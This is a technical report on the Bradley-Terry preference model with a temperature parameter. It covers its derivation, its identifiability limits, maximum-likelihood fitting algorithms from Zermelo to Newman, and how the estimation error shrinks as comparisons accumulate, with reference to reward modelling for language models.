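# The Bradley-Terry Preference Model with a Temperature: Maximum-Likelihood Reward Estimation and Its Limit as Data Grow

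## Pairwise choices, the logistic curve and the temperature

The Bradley-Terry model gives every option a number and uses the difference between two numbers to predict the probability that a person will pick one option over the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the same model for tournaments in 1929. Statisticians have since used it to rank sports teams, consumer products and academic journals. AI developers use it to learn what people like. Annotators mark the better of two answers from a language model, and a computer then fits a score to each answer, called its *reward*, that best accounts for their choices.

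With enough data, the fitted rewards usually converge, but they may not converge to the quantity one wanted to estimate. It is harder to tell whether they do when the comparisons come from many people who disagree.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Scores, say from 1 to 5, are an alternative to pairwise choices, but they are hard to compare across people because one person's 4 is another's 3.

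Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested the two formats in seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each experiment randomly split 100 workers between giving numbers and comparing pairs, on tasks such as judging the areas of circles or guessing ages from photographs. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items got the higher number. Direct comparison was faster in all seven tasks and less error-prone in six. For the circles, comparison had an error rate of 6% and a median time of 98 seconds, against 17% and 181 seconds for numbers. The exception was rating advertising tag-lines, where numbers had a slightly lower error rate (42% against 44%), but that task had no right answer, so "error" only meant that workers disagreed.

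Experts also agreed more when comparing than when rating in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 15 specialists did both for the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists assigned to each category of painting. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), which could by itself make the rankings more stable, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a much smaller study with eight participants, also found comparisons quicker and more consistent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons for much the same reason when they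 trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgments of one- to two-second clips.

Comparisons have drawbacks, though. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a thumbs-up is ambiguous because evaluators mean different things by it, while a comparison is unambiguous but purely relative. Knowing which of the two worst job applicants is better is little help in choosing whom to hire. Comparisons can also magnify trivial differences in tone or style, according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), and they can form cycles, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. A choice alone also doesn't show how much better the winner was. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labelers also gave a figure for how much the better answer was worth to them. They reported that this took only about 6–10% longer, and training on the figures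 cut the squared error in predicted reward differences by 56% compared with training on choices alone. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger for ranking options than for measuring amounts.

### From noisy utilities to the logistic curve

Write r(x) for the reward of option x, and x ≻ y for "x beats y". The model is

P(x ≻ y) = σ(β(r(x) − r(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that maps any reward difference to a number between 0 and 1. The constant β > 0 is the *inverse temperature*, and the *temperature* is τ = 1/β. The larger β is (the lower the temperature), the more strongly choices favor the option with the higher reward. The inverse of the logistic function is the *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), so the log-odds of the choice probability p equal β times the reward difference.

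| Inverse temperature β | Temperature τ | Chance the better option wins, gap of 1 | Same, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

The logistic curve follows from a simple model of noisy perception. Suppose a person attaches a *utility* u(x) to each option x but perceives it imperfectly, so that on a given occasion x seems worth u(x) + ε_x and y seems worth u(y) + ε_y. The person picks whichever seems better. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) assume the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution of scale 1/β, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. Each error falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−βz)).

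The rest is a short calculation. Set a = e^(βu(x)) and b = e^(βu(y)). The perceived value of y falls below a level t with probability exp(−b·e^(−βt)), and the perceived value of x lands at t with density βa·e^(−βt)·exp(−a·e^(−βt)). Multiplying the two and integrating over t gives the chance that x comes out ahead. The substitution s = e^(−βt) turns that integral into

∫₀^∞ a·e^(−(a+b)s) ds = a/(a + b).

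The ratio a/(a + b) is the other common way to write the model. Dividing its numerator and denominator by a gives 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), which is the logistic formula with the person's utility in place of the reward.

The randomness in pairwise choices can also come from differences between annotators. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each annotator is perfectly consistent but has their own bias, so the only random element is which annotator makes the comparison. They derive the same formula and note that the randomness could equally be in the act of choosing.

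An older model uses normal noise. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that the impression a handwriting specimen makes on a judge fluctuates between occasions, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In his simplest case, every specimen fluctuates independently with the same standard deviation s, and the probability becomes Φ(gap/(√2·s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The two models give nearly the same probabilities except at large gaps. If both give the better option 0.88 at some gap, they stay within about a percentage point of each other at all smaller gaps. At two and a half times that gap, the weaker option still has a 0.7% chance of winning under the logistic curve, but only 0.2% under the normal curve. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic version's popularity to empirical fit and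 mathematical convenience. The fit is imperfect, however, since the values that labelers stated in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* were more peaked, with thinner tails, than the logistic shape implies.

When β is 0, every choice is a coin flip and the data carry no information about the rewards. As β grows without limit, the probability that the better option wins approaches 1, however small its lead. Error-free choices reveal only the order of the options, since a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 100 produce the same record. When people make some mistakes, the size of a gap can be estimated from how often they choose the worse option. How much noise gives the most accurate estimates is a question for the theory of estimation errors. Real people probably never choose entirely without error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people slip at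 some constant rate even when the gap is huge.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, and therefore the predicted probabilities too, so no number of comparisons can determine the zero point. Someone has to choose it. Thurstone took one specimen as the origin. Shah and colleagues require the rewards to sum to zero, and so does *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026). The choice is harmless within one list of options, but a reward of 2 in one list can't be compared with a reward of 2 in a separately fitted list. Zhao and colleagues had this problem with their categories of painting, and used the ratings on which experts agreed most to put the comparison-based scores on a common 1-to-5 scale.

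Choices also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves β(r(x) − r(y)) unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of several scores, multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who picks x over y 62% of the time may see a small difference and judge it carefully, or see a large one and judge it carelessly, and the choices alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

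Either β or the scale of the rewards must then be fixed by convention. Most work on reward models sets β = 1 and lets the rewards absorb the scale, an assumption that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit. Theorists who study welfare tend to fix the scale and keep β free. Alipour and Goyal do this by confining utilities to the range from 0 to 1, as do Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Fixing both limits the choice probabilities the model can represent. Shen and colleagues work with reward gaps no larger than 1, and they calculate that a temperature of 1 would then keep every choice probability between 0.27 and 0.73, however strong the person's preference.

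Papers use "temperature" in conflicting ways. Shen and colleagues use it for τ, which divides the gap. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) also use it for a divisor in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, where "a temperature of 2" refers to σ(z/2). Gölz and colleagues use it for β, which multiplies the gap, so a higher temperature in their paper means less noise. They use τ for a different quantity. This report follows Alipour and Goyal in calling β the inverse temperature.

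Two other quantities are easily confused with τ. The first is a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. The arithmetic is similar, but the sampling temperature describes the model that writes the answers, whereas τ describes the people who judge them. The second is the β of *direct preference optimization*, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward first. That β is the weight on a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but it is especially confusing because it also appears in the logistic function. Shirali and colleagues explain that the method treats β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of an answer y, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and the starting model give to it. The annotators' inverse temperature in the logistic function is 1.

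### The log-likelihood

Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose there are n comparisons, and in the i-th one option wᵢ beat option lᵢ. If the comparisons are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is the sum

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ(β(r(wᵢ) − r(lᵢ))).

The rewards that maximize ℓ are the *maximum-likelihood estimate*. Each term in ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner, so the term is −0.13 if that probability was 0.88 and −2.12 if it was 0.12. Raising the winner's reward or lowering the loser's increases the term, at a rate equal to β times the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. Comparisons that the model already predicts well therefore have little influence on the rewards.

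If there are only two options and x beats y in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best fit sets the predicted probability that x wins to 0.73, so β times the reward gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. With more options, one set of rewards generally can't match every pair's win rate exactly, so the estimate is a compromise. It exists only if the wins and losses link the options together well enough. Machine-learning papers usually minimize the negative log-likelihood, which they call a *cross-entropy loss*. Christiano and colleagues did this, counting a tie as half a win for each option.

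### Many annotators, and three ways for data to grow

Most data sets pool the answers of many people, whose utilities differ. Let u stand for the utilities of a person drawn at random from the population. The *population preference probability* is

p(x ≻ y) = E[σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))],

where E is the average over people. Gölz and colleagues define it this way, and Shirali and colleagues have the same average over types of user. It is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator, asked once, picks x.

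A value of p = 0.62 can mean that everyone leans slightly toward x, or that 62% of people are sure of x and the rest are sure of y. One answer per person cannot separate the two cases. The value of p also generally differs from the probability that the average utilities would give. If β = 1, half the population favors x by 3, and the other half favors y by 1, the two halves pick x with probabilities 0.95 and 0.27. Then p is 0.61, whereas the average gap of 1 would give 0.73. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so strong preferences affect p less than in proportion to their size. Thurstone was already wary of pooling judges, and thought it safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way".

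"More data" can then mean several things, and the estimate behaves differently under each.

The simplest way for the data to grow is to collect more labels per pair. The options stay fixed, people judge the same pairs repeatedly, and the share of judgments each option wins against another converges to its true probability of winning that comparison.

The number of options can also grow, and each new option adds an unknown reward. Sun and colleagues contrast two cases. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between competing chatbots' answers, had 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A typical data set for training a reward model has N answers and only N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears exactly once. Even a very large data set of this kind doesn't measure any single answer well, so the fit has to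 rely on features that answers share.

The number of annotators can also grow. Gölz and colleagues model n people who each make d comparisons, and let n go to infinity while d stays fixed, possibly at 1. The win shares then approach p(x ≻ y), but no individual's utilities can be recovered. If one person instead judged every pair repeatedly, maximum likelihood would recover that person's utilities up to an added constant. The two data sets could have the same number of labels for every pair, and an analyst who didn't know who gave each label would fit both the same way.

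## Fitting rewards to wins and losses, 1929 to 1957

Zermelo, then Bradley and Terry, and then Lester Ford in 1957 worked out how to fit the model by maximum likelihood. None of the later authors seems to have known of the earlier work. Each started from a different practical problem and added something of their own.

### Chess, roast pork and missing comparisons

In chess tournaments where every pair of players met equally often, organizers sensibly ranked players by wins, counting a draw as half a win. Zermelo, in a paper translated in 2001 as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, pointed out that this rule fails when a tournament ends early, because some players have played more games than others. He instead gave each player x a positive *strength* γ_x, set the probability that x beats y to γ_x/(γ_x + γ_y), and looked for the strengths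 that make the actual results most probable. This is the ratio form of the model given earlier, with γ_x = e^(βr(x)).

According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave no argument for this formula and may not have known that the statistician R. A. Fisher had recently developed maximum likelihood as a general method. Zermelo tried his method on the New York tournament of 1924. Its winner, the former world champion Emanuel Lasker, was also a mathematician and later wrote to him in appreciation. *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001) recounts that statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until two mathematicians in Canada drew attention to it in the mid-1960s.

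Bradley and Terry came to the problem from food research. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, notes that tasters who score food tire after a few samples, and that a wide gap between two samples' scores can shrink when a better third sample is added. Choosing between two samples is easier for a taster. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper supplied what an experimenter needs besides the estimate, including printed tables for small experiments and a test of whether the products differ at all.

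One of their examples already showed the problem of mixed opinions that theorists of reward models study today. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes how two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, while the second preferred it in 7 of 10. In the pooled data the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and the test for a difference between them gave a statistic of 1.07, far below the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5% level. A test for disagreement between the judges gave about 8.5, above the same threshold. The judges apparently did have preferences among the diets, but these conflicted, so the pooled strengths show very little of them.

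Ford treated the problem as pure mathematics. He stated exactly when a set of results determines the strengths and proved that a simple iteration finds them. His method also allows any number of comparisons per pair, including none, whereas Bradley and Terry had assumed the same number for every pair. This flexibility attracted Mister (1971), whose thesis, *Adaptation and Validation of a Computer Ranking for Partially Ordered Data*, proposed a program based on Ford's method to rank jobs in the US Navy.

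### Observed wins equal expected wins

The log-likelihood ℓ depends on r(x) only through the comparisons that involve x. Adding up the rates of change given earlier, positive for x's wins and negative for its losses, gives

∂ℓ/∂r(x) = β(W_x − Σ_y n_xy·σ(β(r(x) − r(y)))),

where W_x is the number of comparisons that x won and n_xy is the number between x and y. At the maximum this derivative is zero for every option, so

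W_x = Σ_y n_xy·σ(β(r(x) − r(y))).

These are the *likelihood equations*. The left side is the number of wins x had, and the right side is x's expected number of wins against the same opponents under the fitted model.

Bradley illustrates them with a taste test of four versions of one product. The first version won 28 of 140 comparisons with the second, 15 of 54 with the third and 23 of 57 with the fourth, or 66 in all. The fitted model gives expected wins of 24.1, 17.3 and 24.5. Each differs somewhat from the actual count, but they add up to 66 apart from rounding. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but both were compared with the first two, so the model can still predict that the third would win 62% of the time.

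The only results in the equations are each option's total wins, so for a fixed schedule of comparisons, the estimate does not depend on which opponents an option beat. Zermelo proved that if all pairs meet equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their win totals, so the old chess rule and the new method give the same ranking. According to Glickman, Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that no other model based on rating differences has this property.

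Maximum likelihood makes the model's expected win totals equal the observed ones even when the choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, so we can ask what the estimate converges to when annotators disagree.

### When a finite estimate exists

The second derivative of log σ(t) is −σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is negative for every t, so log σ is concave. Each term of ℓ applies log σ to β times a difference between two rewards, so each term is concave in the rewards, and so is their sum. A concave function reaches its global maximum wherever all its first derivatives are zero, so any rewards that satisfy all the likelihood equations maximize the likelihood.

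Several sets of rewards could still tie for the maximum. The function ℓ is flat only in directions that leave the gap between every compared pair unchanged. If the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any two options, the only such direction is adding the same constant to every reward, and fixing the zero point removes it. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) proves that the maximum, if it exists, is unique if and only if the graph is connected. The argument works for rewards but not for strengths, since ℓ is not generally concave in γ.

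A concave function may have no maximum at all. The function log σ(t) itself rises toward 0 forever as t grows. Ford's condition rules this out:

*However one splits the options into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other.*

Suppose the condition fails, so that one group never lost to the other. If the groups never met, the results contain no information about the gap between them. If they did meet, the first group won every time, and raising all of its rewards by the same amount makes those wins more probable without changing the probability of any other result. Each further increase raises ℓ again, so ℓ has no maximum.

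Now suppose the condition holds and the rewards move toward infinity in a direction that changes at least one gap. By Ford's condition, at least one of the options whose rewards rise fastest has lost to an option outside that group. The model's probability for that result falls toward zero, so its logarithm falls without limit. No other term can offset this, because a log-probability is never above 0. So ℓ goes to minus infinity in every such direction, and the maximum lies at finite rewards.

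Equivalently, the condition requires a chain of wins from every option to every other. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, the three options meet the condition even though no two of them have beaten each other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit both Zermelo and Ford with proving that the condition is necessary and sufficient. They also study how likely it is, before anyone collects the data, that the condition will hold, which is a serious concern when there are many options and few comparisons.

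Glickman considers Zermelo's analysis more detailed than Ford's because Zermelo also dealt with tournaments that fail the condition. He split them into "prime" tournaments, which are groups of players that either satisfy the condition or contain a single player. He showed that when these groups have a clear order, one can fit each group separately, and the ratio of a lower-group player's strength to a higher-group player's approaches zero.

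### The classical iteration

Written in strengths, the likelihood equation is W_x = Σ_y n_xy·γ_x/(γ_x + γ_y). Taking γ_x out of the sum and dividing gives

γ_x = W_x / Σ_y [n_xy/(γ_x + γ_y)].

This isn't yet a solution, because γ_x also appears on the right. But it suggests a procedure, which Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford all used in nearly the same form:

1. Start with any positive strengths, for example 1 for every option.
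2. Put the current strengths into the right-hand side to get a new strength for each option.
3. Rescale the new strengths to fit the chosen convention, for example by making one of them equal to 1.
4. Repeat until the strengths stop changing.

In an example with three options and ten comparisons per pair, A beats B 7 to 3, B beats C 6 to 4, and A beats C 8 to 2, so the win totals are 15, 9 and 6. If all strengths start at 1, each denominator is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10. Dividing the win totals by 10 gives first-pass strengths of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, or 2.5, 1.5 and 1 after rescaling to make C equal to 1.

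| Pass | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 1.57 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.79 | 1.56 | 1 |

The order of the options is right after one pass, but the size of A's lead takes longer to settle because each pass removes only about half of the remaining error. The final strengths of 3.79, 1.56 and 1 have logarithms of 1.33, 0.44 and 0. They imply that A beats B with probability 0.709, B beats C with probability 0.609 and A beats C with probability 0.791. A's expected number of wins is therefore 7.09 + 7.91 = 15, which matches the observed total, but the expected wins within each pair differ from the observed wins by 0.09.

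Because only the totals matter, very different results can give the same strengths. If A had beaten B 9 to 1 and C only 6 to 4, while B beat C 8 to 2, the totals would still be 15, 9 and 6. But the fit would be much worse, because the model would still give A about a 7 in 10 chance of beating B. To check the fit, Bradley recommends squaring the gap between each observed and expected count, dividing by the expected count and adding up the results. The sum is 0.01 for the original data and 5.5 for the altered data. A sum above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

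Taking the logarithm of each strength and dividing by β gives the rewards. With β = 1 they are 1.33, 0.44 and 0. With β = 2 they are 0.67, 0.22 and 0, and with β = 0.5 they are 2.66, 0.88 and 0. The predicted probability that A beats C is 0.791 in all three cases, because β(r(A) − r(C)) is always 1.33. Bradley and Terry advised judging differences between products by the logarithms of the strengths, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reprints. Chess ratings are also logarithms of strengths, on a larger scale. In the Elo system, which Glickman traces back to Zermelo's model, every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so β is about 0.0058 and the three options would have ratings of 231, 77 and 0.

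### Options that never lose

Suppose A had won all 20 of its comparisons, with B still beating C 6 to 4. The likelihood equation for A then has no finite solution, because A's expected number of wins is below 20 at any finite reward. The likelihood keeps rising as r(A) grows, so the estimate goes to infinity. B and C keep a finite gap of log(6/4) = 0.41, which comes entirely from their ten comparisons with each other. For an option that never wins, the estimated reward goes to minus infinity.

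This can easily happen by chance. Suppose there are only two options and the true reward gap is 2 (with β = 1), so the better option wins each comparison with probability 0.88. It wins all of ten comparisons 28% of the time, and the estimated gap is then infinite. For this reason, Hunter warns against treating the usual standard errors as the estimate's real standard deviation.

A crude remedy is to leave such options out. Hunter dropped four racing drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. The program that Mister adapted removed unbeaten and winless items, then added 0.00001 to every cell of the table of wins in case the remaining items still fell into unlinked groups. Adding a constant makes every estimate finite, but the size of the estimate then depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. Ten wins and no losses against a single rival would give a log-odds of 13.8 with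 a constant of 0.00001, and 4.6 with 0.1.

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) uses a prior, an assumption about the rewards made before seeing the data. Under this prior, a player's probability of beating an average player is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. With β = 1, this is the same as adding two fictitious games for each player, one won and one lost, against an opponent with a strength of 1. Every player has then both beaten and lost to the same opponent, so Ford's condition always holds. In the example with an unbeaten A, the log-strengths become 3.34, 0.35 and 0.

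The prior also biases estimates toward the middle. In the original example, where A had lost five times and the estimates were finite without a prior, the same prior shrinks the log-strengths from 1.33 and 0.44 to 1.23 and 0.41. When A is unbeaten, the data support any sufficiently large value, and the prior determines the estimate of 3.34. If A's true lead over C were 6, twenty straight wins would still produce 3.34.

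A penalty on large rewards has a similar effect. If one subtracts λ·Σr(x)² from ℓ, for some λ > 0, the likelihood equations become

W_x − (expected wins of x) = 2λr(x)/β.

An option with a positive reward now has fewer expected wins than it actually won, and an option with a negative reward has more. If λ stays fixed while the number of comparisons per pair grows, the gap becomes negligible relative to the win totals, and the bias shrinks toward zero.

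Once the fit includes a penalty, changing β changes the predictions unless λ is adjusted to match. This is because doubling β halves the rewards needed for the same predictions, which cuts the penalty on them to a quarter.

Researchers can also confine the rewards to a fixed range, which guarantees that an estimate exists. Bong and Rinaldo object that this requires knowing the range in advance, which is unrealistic in many settings. When the best and worst options are far apart in reward, a range that is too narrow excludes the true rewards.

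### Faster ways to the same maximum

Since ℓ has a single maximum, the choice of algorithm affects the computing time but not the answer. Hunter's analysis explains why the classical iteration works. In terms of strengths, ℓ contains the terms −log(γ_x + γ_y), each of which involves two strengths. The logarithm is concave, so it lies below its tangent lines. Replacing each log(γ_x + γ_y) with its tangent at the current strengths therefore gives a function that equals ℓ there and is never above it elsewhere. This function can be maximized over each strength separately, which gives exactly the classical update. Any step that raises this lower function raises ℓ by at least as much, so no pass can make the fit worse. Hunter calls this *minorization–maximization*, or MM, and uses it to derive similar algorithms for models with home advantage, ties, and rankings of more than two competitors.

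The main alternative was Newton's method, which uses the curvature of ℓ to take larger steps. Hunter compared it with the MM algorithm on the finishing orders of 83 drivers in the 2002 NASCAR season. The MM algorithm took 26 passes and 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Newton's method took 10 steps but 14.45 million operations, because every step inverts a large matrix. Some Newton steps also lowered the likelihood, and Hunter had to replace 4 of the 10 with MM steps.

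The classical iteration can still be very slow. In Mister's tests the ranking settled within three passes, but in two of the four categories the strengths were still changing after fifty. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) finds that the iteration converges at essentially the same rate as plain gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the likelihood.

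Newman found a faster method by rearranging the likelihood equation. Let w_xy be the number of times x beat y. Subtracting the expected wins that come from comparisons x actually won leaves

Σ_y w_xy·γ_y/(γ_x + γ_y) = Σ_y w_yx·γ_x/(γ_x + γ_y).

On the left is the model's probability of a loss, summed over the comparisons that x won. On the right is its probability of a win, summed over those that x lost. Solving for the γ_x in the numerator on the right gives the new update:

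γ_x = Σ_y [w_xy·γ_y/(γ_x + γ_y)] / Σ_y [w_yx/(γ_x + γ_y)].

In the three-option example, with strengths updated one at a time, this rule takes four passes to bring A's strength to 3.79, while the classical rule takes eleven. The gains were larger in Newman's tests. For 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 games, the average number of passes fell from 1,270 to 12. On real data, the new rule was 41 times faster for age comparisons of 9,097 photographs, but only 3.4 times faster for 32 American football teams. With the prior included, it was about 3 to 22 times faster. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the rule to contests among more than two competitors and reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times.

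The gain depends on updating the strengths one at a time and using each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, prove that Newman's rule may never converge if all strengths are updated at once, whereas the classical rule converges either way. For example, if there are only two options and x beats y 73 times in 100, Newman's rule sets γ_x to (73/27)·γ_y and γ_y to (27/73)·γ_x. Updating them in turn gives the correct ratio of 2.7 after the first update, and the second doesn't change it. Updating both at once from equal strengths gives a ratio of 7.3, then 1 on the next pass, and the ratio keeps alternating between these two values forever.

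## How error shrinks when the same pairs are judged again

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true, with one set of rewards and one known β determining the probabilities of every judgment. Suppose also that the judgments are independent and that the list of options stays fixed while people judge the same pairs repeatedly. The maximum-likelihood estimate then converges to the true rewards, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy still varies enormously with β.

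### Why the estimate converges

An estimate is *consistent* if the probability that it lies close to the truth approaches 1 as the data grow, however strictly one defines "close". Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, credit an early consistency proof to Dykstra in 1960 and give a short one of their own. By the law of large numbers, the share of comparisons that x wins against y approaches the true probability p. The estimate depends continuously on these shares, so it approaches whatever estimate the exact probabilities would produce. With exact probabilities, the average log-likelihood for a pair is

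p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q),

where q is the fitted probability. This expression is largest when q = p. The true rewards make q equal to p for every pair at once, so no other rewards can do better.

Only the last step requires the model to be true. If no set of rewards matches all the probabilities, the estimate still converges, but to rewards that match them only approximately.

A finite estimate must also exist, which requires Ford's condition. This condition becomes almost certain to hold as labels accumulate, because at any finite reward gap the weaker option eventually wins a comparison. With a gap of 2 and β = 1, the better option has only a 0.2% chance of winning all of its first fifty comparisons. In their paper on Zermelo-type iterations, Han and colleagues prove that the estimate is consistent if the comparison graph is connected and the number of labels on the least-judged compared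 pair keeps growing. Some pairs can have far more labels than others, and some can have none.

### The standard error for one pair

Take a single pair with true gap Δ = r(x) − r(y), so that x wins with probability p = σ(βΔ). If x wins a comparison, the log-likelihood of that label rises with Δ at the rate β(1 − p). If x loses, it falls at the rate βp. These rates average out to zero, and their variance is

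p·β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

This variance is the *Fisher information* in one label. If it is large, a small change in the gap noticeably changes how well the model fits the data, so we can estimate the gap precisely. The information in n independent labels is n times as large.

Classical theory adds that the estimate is *asymptotically normal*. For large n its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a variance of one over the total information:

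Var(estimated gap) ≈ 1/(nβ²p(1 − p)).

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If x wins 73 of 100 comparisons and β = 1, the estimated gap is 0.99 and its standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27), or 0.23. The 95% confidence interval is still wide, from 0.55 to 1.44.

When the two options are nearly equal, p(1 − p) is close to 1/4 and the standard error is about 2/(β√n). A standard error of 0.1 then takes 400 labels if β = 1 and 1,600 if β = 0.5. Halving either β or the target standard error quadruples the number of labels needed.

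With few labels, the estimate also tends to exaggerate the gap, because the log-odds curve gets steeper as the probability nears 0 or 1. This bias shrinks like 1/n, faster than the standard error. For a gap of 2 and fifty labels at β = 1, the bias is about 0.07 and the standard error is 0.44.

### Why very decisive choices are uninformative

Less noise can increase the standard error, because p also depends on β. As choices become more decisive, p(1 − p) falls toward zero, which can outweigh the effect of the factor β² in the formula. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1.

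| Inverse temperature β | Gap near 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 400 | 510 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 100 | 240 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 25 | 350 | 1,000,000 |

To see why the last column explodes, rewrite the variance of the estimated log-odds as

1/(np(1 − p)) = 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)),

which is one over the expected number of wins plus one over the expected number of losses. The rarer outcome dominates this sum. With β = 4 and a gap of 3, the weaker option wins about once in 160,000 comparisons, and the size of the gap shows only in how often that happens. A thousand labels would almost certainly all favor the same option, and the estimate would be infinite.

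For a given gap, some intermediate level of noise must therefore be best. Write t = βΔ. The information per label is then

β²p(1 − p) = t²σ(t)(1 − σ(t))/Δ².

Information about the size of the gap peaks where its derivative with respect to t is zero. This gives t·tanh(t/2) = 2, whose positive solution is t ≈ 2.4, where the better option wins about 92% of the time. For a gap of 1, that means β ≈ 2.4, or a temperature of about 0.42. Even at this peak, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gap takes about 228 labels.

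When β is fixed, a label gives the most information about its pair's gap if the options are evenly matched, since p(1 − p) peaks at p = 1/2. When β can be chosen, the best value depends on the size of the gap. A gap of 0.5 is easiest to measure at β = 4.8 and a gap of 3 at β = 0.8, so no single temperature is best for a whole list.

### Several options at once

With more than two options, a comparison of x with y also helps to locate everything else that people compared with either of them. The Fisher information becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each option. To derive it, recall that the slope of the log-likelihood in r(x) is β times x's observed wins minus its expected wins. Differentiating again, the observed wins drop out because they don't depend on the rewards, and the slope of σ is σ(1 − σ). Reversing the signs gives the information matrix I:

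- I_xy = −β²n_xy·p_xy(1 − p_xy) for two different options x and y;
- I_xx = Σ_y β²n_xy·p_xy(1 − p_xy).

Here n_xy is the number of comparisons between x and y, and p_xy is the probability that x beats y. Bong and Rinaldo give the same matrix for β = 1, divided by the total number of comparisons. This matrix is a *weighted Laplacian* of the comparison graph. The link between x and y has weight β²n_xy·p_xy(1 − p_xy), which is the information its labels provide about the gap between x and y. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of the links at one option, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the link between two options.

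Every row of the matrix sums to zero because adding the same constant to all rewards has no observable effect. The matrix therefore has no ordinary inverse. Wu and colleagues show that when the rewards are constrained to sum to zero, their variances and covariances come from the *pseudoinverse*, which inverts the matrix in every direction except the one that shifts all rewards equally. They also prove that this constraint gives the smallest total variance of any linear convention for setting the zero point. If an option with few comparisons is the zero point instead, its uncertainty spreads to every other reward. The standard errors of the gaps between rewards are the same under either convention.

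Han, Luo and Xu (2026) interpret the matrix as an electrical network in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. Each compared pair is a wire whose resistance is one over the pair's weight. This resistance is also the variance of the gap estimated from that pair alone. The variance of the estimated gap between any two options is the effective resistance between them, which accounts for all routes through the network.

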